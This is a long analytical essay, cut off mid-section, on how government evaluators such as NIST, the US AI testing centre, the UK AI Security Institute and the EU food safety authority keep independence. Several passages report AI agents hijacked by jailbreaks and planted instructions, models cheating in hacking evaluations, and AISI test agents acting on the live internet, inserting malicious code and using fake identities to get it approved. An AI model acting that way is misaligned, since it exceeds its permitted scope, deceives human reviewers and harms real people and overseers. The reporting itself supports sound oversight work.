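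In February 2014, two months before it withdrew that support, NIST asked for an outside review from its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the present form of the committee that had helped save Astin. For the committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), seven experts examined the case. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA instead of using its own judgement. NIST's staff had concentrated on the methods they understood best, which rested on different mathematics. One staff member told the reviewers that NIST had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" It should have asked whether a standard ought to include any method that could hide one.

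The experts attributed much of this to NIST's limited expertise. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, wrote that NIST would almost certainly have to hire more cryptographers and mathematicians to judge algorithms without depending on the NSA. The committee agreed that NIST needed more specialist staff, and said it must be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could also refer a dispute to the defence and commerce secretaries, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. The agencies dropped that clause in 2010, after the standard had come out.

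The review was limited because the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST for release, and the experts finished their reports before seeing some of the relevant documents. An outside panel can examine an evaluator's dealings with a secretive partner only as far as the partner allows. NIST did promise to acknowledge all NSA contributions to its standards, and it completed a revised process for writing standards in March 2016.

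AI evaluators have partners like this too. They may depend on a developer to explain how a model works, or on an intelligence agency to describe the attackers they should test for. NIST published its standard, which allowed outsiders to find both flaws within about a year. Outsiders cannot check a test that uses a secret model and classified scenarios, so the evaluator's own staff have to be good enough to notice when a partner's contribution is wrong.

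### Face recognition: an ordinary success

NIST began its Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000 and has run it continuously since 2017. Developers submit compiled software that fits an interface NIST specifies. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see. These come from government collections such as visa applications and police mugshots. Testing is free, companies from any country may take part, and NIST publishes the results under each developer's name. Naming brands caused the bureau trouble in 1950, but these companies agree to be named when they enter.

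Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST counts two kinds of error: false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. To compare products fairly, NIST therefore sets the same false positive rate for all of them, such as one in a million, and measures how many genuine matches each product misses.

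In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a report on how these errors varied between demographic groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. False negatives varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three. Many algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that more varied training data might help. In searches of a mugshot database, false positives were most common for African American women, who therefore faced a higher risk of false accusation. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in these searches.

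These findings were awkward for the companies and for the government, since the Department of Homeland Security was introducing face recognition at airports. NIST published them anyway. This is modest evidence of actual independence, because the report named no acceptable error rate and did not say whether anyone should stop using the technology. NIST also controlled the photographs, the computers and the scoring, so it did not have to trust a partner as it had trusted the NSA. It could test this way because a false match is a clear error and a developer can hand over a working copy of its software. Developers of the largest AI models rarely let a copy leave their own systems.

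Participation was voluntary, and Amazon had not submitted its Rekognition service, saying that NIST's test did not suit cloud-based software. Police forces that used Rekognition could learn nothing about its error rates from the 2019 report.

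## The US AI evaluation centre, 2023 to 2026

NIST's AI evaluation centre has had three names in three years and has served two presidents with different views of its purpose. It is therefore the fullest test so far of how an evaluation unit inside an agency copes with political change.

The centre began with an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. According to NIST, its tasks under the order included benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, testing environments and guidelines for red teaming. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute the next month, at Biden's direction. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the order, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) later described the change as reversing "harmful" policies. The Commerce Department did not close the institute after the order was revoked.

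In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed in NIST and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, judged that the institute's core mission continued under the new name.

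That was largely true of the testing. The current remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still covers voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But the centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In the US centre, one small team handles both promotion and safety, which the EU's AI Office at least keeps in separate units.

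### Reports on Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the centre to study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out that September. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

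The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

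Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered one Chinese company, so they could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general. His statement also gives readers a reason to distrust the results, because a unit with orders to advance American industry has a motive to find foreign rivals weak. It could make them look weak without falsifying anything, by choosing benchmarks on which they do badly.

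The centre took precautions against this in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published in May. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to check that it was running the model properly. To combine the benchmarks, it borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The method assumes that a model solves a task with this probability:

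1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The centre estimated ability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability with that of American models released earlier, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

That figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The centre gave mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, software and hacking equal weight, which is reasonable, but a study of mathematics alone would have found the two models nearly level. Keeping PortBench private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents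 outsiders from rerunning the test, so readers have to trust the centre.

Other estimates suggest that the centre was roughly right. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek put the lag at three to six months in its own technical paper, and other estimates put China about seven months behind. The centre was less fair in describing DeepSeek's position, because it said that the company's data put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old and left out the company's own estimate of three to six months.

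The centre has also published results that did not suit Lutnick's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but it later found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, gave mixed results on censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The model also narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests.

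NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is probably the most credible report, because the British government's institute, which has no orders to promote American industry, co-published it. It came out in July, a week after Moonshot released the model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

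The numbers in these reports are more trustworthy than politicians' statements about them. The bigger problem is that the centre leaves some findings unpublished. In September 2025 NIST said that the centre had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The public can therefore read a government report on a Chinese model's weaknesses but has to rely on the developer to learn about an American model's.

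### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over the centre, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The administration and the company had fallen out earlier that year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

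Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment had been interim from the start. Others suspected that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

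Allen Astin kept his post in 1953 because his staff threatened to leave and scientific societies defended him before his resignation took effect. Burns had been in his post for less than a week, too short a time to win that kind of support. A new institution similarly has few former employees or longstanding users to defend it.

The centre also had little influence over the most important decision about an AI model that year. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to American technology, against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then negotiated with the administration for 18 days, according to CyberScoop.

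Transformer reports that Fall's team appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But the tests seem to have mattered less than a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Being part of the department that issued the order did not guarantee the centre a say in it.

### A testing framework led by other agencies

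On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order on testing advanced models. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the centre. The order put three bodies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, was only one of the officials they had to consult. This consulting role was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

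The order set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

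Involving the NSA made sense because it knows far more about hacking than a measurement agency does. The choice of the cybersecurity agency was harder to justify by its competence. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

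The White House did not publish the framework it finalised in August, so the centre's part in it is unclear. Transformer reported in July that the centre would have a "crucial" role, and the centre's remit puts it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The NSA probably runs the classified hacking tests and the centre does much of the rest, but outsiders can't check this or find out what score makes a model "covered".

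Nor can outside researchers look for flaws in the classified tests, as they did with the NSA's encryption method.

### The halt in publication

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The instruction came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

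This concern is reasonable, since a detailed report on what a model can attack would help attackers choose a model. It would justify withholding particular details, or delaying a report until companies had fixed the weaknesses, but it doesn't explain a pause on every report, including those on censorship or cost.

The pause initially had two exceptions, both involving Chinese models. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out six weeks after the pause began, and the centre also assessed GLM-5.2, which was released in mid-June. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

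Members of both parties objected. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House praising the reports for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In early August Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the administration assessed advanced models and how it decided to limit access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026).

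Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, then wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked why Burns and Fall had gone, why the centre had removed documents about its agreements with developers, and what justified blocking its reports. He also asked whether it would test future Chinese models for propaganda, since its latest reports had not covered this. The May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro contained no censorship results either, so the June pause can't fully explain the omission.

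### A second AI testing programme at NIST

On 27 July NIST opened another AI evaluation programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, under a different division. NIST (2026) gave a scientific reason for doing so, to test models on data they could not have trained on. Researchers submit data nobody else has seen and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them all the same way. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

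This is close to the method that worked for face recognition, and it suits a measurement agency. NIST did not say why it kept the new programme separate from the centre, but the two do different work. The centre looks for dangerous abilities, often under agreements with individual companies, while the programme measures performance on useful tasks and is open to anyone who accepts its rules. Separation also lets NIST measure AI away from the dispute over the centre, whether or not it intended this.

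Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as part of the administration's work on model safety. The programme's first tasks will not show whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network, so they can't replace the reports the centre no longer publishes.

### Closer to the White House

The centre changed its name a second time after Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, so the centre's subject stayed the same.

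The change in the centre's reporting line matters much more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre. The Associated Press's report of an informal reporting line to the White House came about four weeks later.

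Critics who fear that the White House will suppress the centre's findings have some evidence. The White House had already removed one director, and Cairncross had helped stop the public reports. Evaluators who report to him would need his goodwill to publish anything he dislikes. A centre that reports privately could also soften a finding without the public knowing.

The more favourable view is that the move would finally bring the evaluators close to the people who make decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The Mythos episode supports this view, because the centre's tests appear to have had little influence while senior officials fought over what to do.

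The centre could gain influence and money while the public learns less about its findings. Those gains are still mostly a prediction, but the interference already happened while the centre was formally part of NIST. Keeping it there would therefore not be enough to protect its findings.

The move may not bring more influence either. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. By early December Clayton was also leading a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which had issued guidance on AI compliance. Moving the centre's officials closer to Kratsios and Cairncross will help less if Clayton ends up making the important decisions.

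### What the lack of a statute changed

No law established the centre, so the administration could easily change its name, remit, leadership and publication policy without asking Congress. A president who wanted to stop a legally required report would have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it, and either would attract attention. In 2026 officials only had to give an instruction, and the public learned of it because someone told a newspaper.

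The same flexibility may have helped the centre survive. Trump's administration associated the centre with Biden and could have closed it, but instead renamed it and gave it tasks the administration preferred. The centre kept testing American models throughout. A statute describing it as a safety institute might have made that compromise harder.

A statute would also have to do more than create the centre. NIST has had a statute since 1901, and it did not stop a commerce secretary from dismissing Astin or locking away the battery circular. The House Science Committee (2026) bill would establish the centre in law but keep it in NIST, under the commerce secretary. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige anyone to publish its findings.

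When Khanna wrote to ask why the centre had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship, he had no law to cite. He relied instead on Trump's own AI Action Plan, whose words "as appropriate" let the administration decide when to publish.

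## A unit inside a ministry: the UK AI Security Institute

Like the US centre, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own, and a minister can change its name or remit with a written statement. It has still kept publishing and has grown under three prime ministers from two parties, more because they wanted it than because the law protected it.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

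The Star traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak's government set up a taskforce that year, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who came from outside the civil service and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. A small team in a new ministry would normally have to bargain with other departments for staff, computers and classified information, and access to the prime minister probably made that easier.

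When the taskforce became an institute in November 2023, the UK government said the institute would not regulate and would not be responsible for any decision to release a model. The founding paper called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", which does not imply independence from ministers.

The institute grew quickly. It says it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024 and had more than 30 researchers by May. It now reports over 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Exceptions to the usual civil service rules on pay and hiring helped it recruit. Hogarth still chairs it, but no law gives him or a board any powers, so his influence depends on ministers listening to him.

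Andy Burnham's reorganisation of Whitehall in 2026 left some confusion about which department holds the institute. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works for both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But the government's official list of the changes assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office, which also issued Narayan's statement to Parliament about it in September.

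The move has complicated parliamentary scrutiny. The MPs who have examined the institute most closely sit on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose formal remit is the business department. In July 2026 they asked to meet the institute. In September their chair, Byrne, complained to the institute's director that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

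The institute gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, so its representatives could not easily have contradicted government policy.

### Tests, software and trends

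The institute is best known for testing models before release. In late 2024 it published two such evaluations jointly with the US centre, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. In 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and then of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated network attacks.

In September the institute reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The institute relies on OpenAI's goodwill for access, so its publication of a finding that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed is good evidence of actual independence from industry.

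Inspect, the institute's testing software, has been free for anyone to use since spring 2024. An evaluator writes a task, and Inspect runs it on a model, which can use tools and work over many steps. A second model can then grade the answers. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests, secure environments for running them, and a tool for searching the long transcripts produced by agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Outsiders can examine the software behind the institute's tests and use the same methods on models they have access to, but they can't rerun a secret test on an unreleased model.

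AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of test results to show how quickly models' abilities were improving. Ministers use a trend more easily than a score on one model. In September 2026 Narayan cited to Parliament the institute's estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that pace.

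The trends report also had a political launch. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* quoted Narayan on how seriously Britain took responsible AI development, and Jade Leung, who then worked for both the prime minister and the institute. The government introduced the results to readers as evidence of its own success, though this doesn't make them less reliable.

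### Who decides what to publish

The institute publishes much more than the US centre now does, but still only a selection of its results. Its 2026 reports on named models covered hacking and whether models behave as intended, but not chemical or biological weapons, where a detailed result could help an attacker. The institute also tells developers privately about weaknesses in their models. Its tests had found many such weaknesses by March 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

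No statute specifies who decides what to withhold. The institute's directors presumably make most of the choices, but they are civil servants acting for a minister who can overrule them. Under the founding paper, the institute was to "appropriately share its findings", which gives ministers as much discretion as "as appropriate" does in Trump's AI Action Plan.

British ministers do not appear to have used that discretion as the White House did. The institute kept publishing through the summer and autumn of 2026, including the joint report on Kimi K3 that the US centre released during its pause. But outsiders might not know if a minister had stopped a single report.

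### The renaming of February 2025

Ministers have used their control over the institute's remit more openly. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He told MPs that its work did not centre on free speech "or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

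Kyle said the new name better reflected what the team had always prioritised. That was only partly true, because the founding paper listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects of the team's early evaluations.

The institute's work narrowed less than the announcement suggested. Seven months later it published a study of whether chatbots misinform voters, and it has since studied how they persuade people and why they flatter users. Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with bias. A government is entitled to choose what its evaluators study, and the original list was probably too long for one team. But Kyle removed a politically contentious subject with a written statement, and a later minister could remove another in the same way.

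### Testers who also advise

Several of the institute's leaders have also worked directly for the prime minister. Its director, Henry de Zoete, previously advised a prime minister on AI. In September 2026 Leung gave up her two full-time jobs and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which leads wider work on AI for the prime minister. The Cabinet Office said she was stepping back because of personal circumstances, so the move didn't reflect a government decision to separate testing from advising. Her new posts still combine the two roles, though she no longer runs the institute's technical work.

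The measures the government announced on 12 October brought the institute further into policy. It is working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, on how the state should respond to a major incident involving AI agents. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) also gave it a significant role in shaping technical standards. The institute published its first views on good practice for developers the same day.

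The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) went out in the names of both the ministry and the institute. It announced that the institute was now evaluating the latest models, after a September report, relayed in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, that Anthropic had withheld its newest one. It also carried Narayan's message that developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. A minister can reasonably announce that policy, but the institute is not supposed to take part in release decisions, and a developer could fairly wonder whether the institute's testers had already taken a side.

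### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell signed the four-page letter to Burnham. They wrote that developers had begun using AI to help build new models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up progress. They were very unsure how far this would go, and whether AI could ever produce more capable AI without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes their warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

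Burnham went further than the passages he read out when he appeared before MPs as prime minister on 30 November. After reading the passage on AI building AI, he said in his own words that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The Straits Times mistakenly attributed that phrase to the institute's letter. In a statement the same day, Burnham called the moment "a dangerous tipping point". Within hours, he had turned a heavily qualified judgement into a firmer one. Because the letter was public, readers could compare his remarks and the newspaper's report with the original wording.

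They could do so because Burnham asked the institute to release the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He used the letter to introduce four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks.

The institute also stood to gain. Burnham announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, offered its expertise to other countries, and noted that the Budget had put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services. An evaluator whose role grows when ministers are worried has an incentive to worry them, so political pressure on a government evaluator won't always favour reassurance. There is no sign that this incentive influenced the letter, which stressed its own uncertainty.

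The same people can probably advise ministers and publish neutral findings as long as outsiders can tell the advice from the findings. This worked well in April 2026, when anyone could compare ministers' advice to businesses with the institute's published evidence. The institute published its results on Mythos, and two ministers then wrote to business leaders urging company boards to take cybersecurity seriously, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

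The November letter is harder to assess because its main conclusion was a forecast, and no test can establish whether safety research will keep up with AI. Ministers still have good reason to ask people who see unreleased models for their best guess. The danger is that advisers learn which answer would help the prime minister and then have to decide whether to publish a test result that undermines his plan. It would be safer if researchers published results on a timetable that ministers don't control and the directors gave their advice separately. The institute already publishes its results separately, but nothing stops ministers from controlling the timetable.

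### An incident in the institute's own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find the limits of what the models could do.

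In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused it. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

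The incident raises doubts about the institute's competence. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. They found it through general network monitoring, because they had no system for watching the tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to treat the task as impossible within its limits.

The institute had some warning, since a week earlier it had reported that models cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. It admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

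AISI did better at disclosing the incident. In August it published the numbers, its own mistakes and a technical report, and said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, carry out an independent review. In October AISI (2026) followed up with an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions. These reports embarrassed both the institute and the government, so they are evidence of actual independence. That evidence is not conclusive, because the agent had left traces on a public website and contacted members of the public, so the incident would have been hard to hide.

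The report was also rather generous to the institute, calling it "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, gave the government's blunter account, telling Parliament on 7 September that existing best practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. That was awkward for the institute because it publishes its own guidelines for containing AI agents.

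The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and strengthened its security with help from the NCSC. Being inside government was an advantage here, because a university team might have waited longer for that help. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, and could resume most evaluations.

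The institute investigated itself, and the minister responsible for it reported to Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. A reporting law would need to cover the government's own evaluators as well as companies.

### Whether to give the institute a statute

Proposals to put the institute on a statutory footing differ. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, proposes an independent arm's-length body that would improve testing methods and support outside safety assessments but not regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the institute to become a regulator that licenses developers of the most advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, has argued for legal powers to obtain models and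 information, as part of a regulatory system that can act on the results.

These reforms would solve different problems. If Parliament wrote the institute's remit into law, a minister could not narrow it as Kyle did. The institute would still need a separate legal power to get access to a model its developer wanted to withhold. Licensing would go further, but companies might then talk less openly to the testers.

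ControlAI says that ministers promised to make the institute a statutory body in their response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals published in January 2025. Nearly two years later they had not done so. In August 2026 Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In November the business committee called for new powers and pointed out that the voluntary system doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

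Narayan unintentionally made an argument for legislation in his October speech. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The four inspectors were far too few, but they had a legal right to enter the mills, while the institute's more than 100 experts have no comparable right of access.

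The main argument for leaving the institute unchanged is speed. In May 2024 it described itself as "a startup inside the government" and argued that the state could keep pace with AI only if it could "ship fast and iterate". Its early record supports this. It was testing unreleased models within about three months, while the EU's safety unit, which was backed by legislation, had no head for a year and a half.

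That comparison doesn't show that informality made the difference, because the British team also had more money, a prime minister's backing and freedom from normal pay rules. Starting without a statute was still sensible in 2023, since a bill would have taken months to pass and nobody yet knew what the institute should do. The argument for going without one is weaker now that the institute has staff, methods and an established role, because Parliament could protect these in law while the testing continued.

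## A separate body set up by statute: the European Food Safety Authority

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has the legal protection that the AI evaluators in London and Washington lack. A 2002 EU law created it as a separate legal body and requires it to publish its findings. EFSA assesses risks in food and animal feed, including those from pesticides, additives, packaging and genetically modified crops. The European Commission, with the member states, then decides what to ban, restrict or allow. The law gives governments little control over EFSA's opinions, and most disputes about its independence have concerned the food industry rather than governments.

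The EU set up EFSA after a run of food crises, above all the one over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". British ministers told the public for years that beef was safe, then announced in March 1996 that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. After that, consumers had good reason to doubt safety assessments from governments that also wanted to protect farmers. One of EFSA's purposes was to restore public confidence, according to its *Ex post Evaluation of the Policy on Independence and Scientific Decision-Making Processes* (2017), a study by the consultancy Deloitte.

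### How the law keeps governments at a distance

The founding law, Regulation 178/2002, divides control over EFSA so that no single minister or commissioner holds it. A management board adopts the budget and the work programme. It also appoints the executive director for a renewable five-year term, from a list the Commission draws up after an open competition. The nominee must answer questions in the European Parliament before taking office.

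Only the board can remove the director, by a majority vote, though the law doesn't require it to give a reason. A commissioner would have to persuade most of the board to dismiss a director as abruptly as the White House removed Collin Burns from the US centre.

The original board had one representative of the Commission and 14 members whom the member states' governments jointly appointed for their competence. Four of the 14 had to have a background in organisations representing consumers or other interests in the food chain. The law therefore limited ministers' influence over the board but reserved places for people from interest groups.

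Panels of outside scientists, not the board or the director, write the scientific opinions. Each panel covers a subject such as pesticides or contaminants. The scientists keep their ordinary jobs, and in 2017 EFSA paid them €385 for each day of meetings. EFSA therefore combines two of the four kinds of home, the statutory body and the panel of outside experts.

EFSA's funding is less secure than its director's position, because it depends on an annual subsidy that the Commission proposes and the Parliament and national governments approve.

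### One opinion, from request to publication

An opinion usually starts with a request from the Commission, the Parliament or a member state. EFSA can also start work on its own initiative, so governments can't keep a subject off its agenda by not asking about it. A request must explain the scientific issue and why it matters to the EU. If the question is unclear, or EFSA has already answered it and nothing new has emerged, EFSA may refuse the request or propose changes, but it must publish its reasons. This makes public part of the negotiation between advisers and officials that Sheila Jasanoff described.

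Requests about new products come with a file of evidence. A company that wants to sell a new sweetener, for example, must prove it is safe, so the company pays for the toxicity studies and submits the results. A panel then judges whether the studies support the company's case, often after a smaller working group has prepared a draft. Panel members must declare at each meeting any interest in the agenda items. Commission officials may attend to clarify a point, but by law they "shall not seek to influence discussions".

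The panel adopts its opinion by majority vote, and EFSA must publish it immediately, along with any minority opinions. Companies can ask EFSA to keep commercial secrets confidential, but conclusions about foreseeable health effects "shall on no account be kept confidential". Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has such a duty to publish.

The Commission can then consider other factors, such as the cost of a ban. It may allow something that worried the panel or restrict something that did not, but by then the panel's findings are already public.

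If EFSA and another EU or national scientific body reach substantially different conclusions, the law also requires them to either resolve the difference or publish a joint document explaining it. That duty does not cover international bodies such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer, with which EFSA disagreed over the weedkiller glyphosate.

### The chair who left for an industry institute

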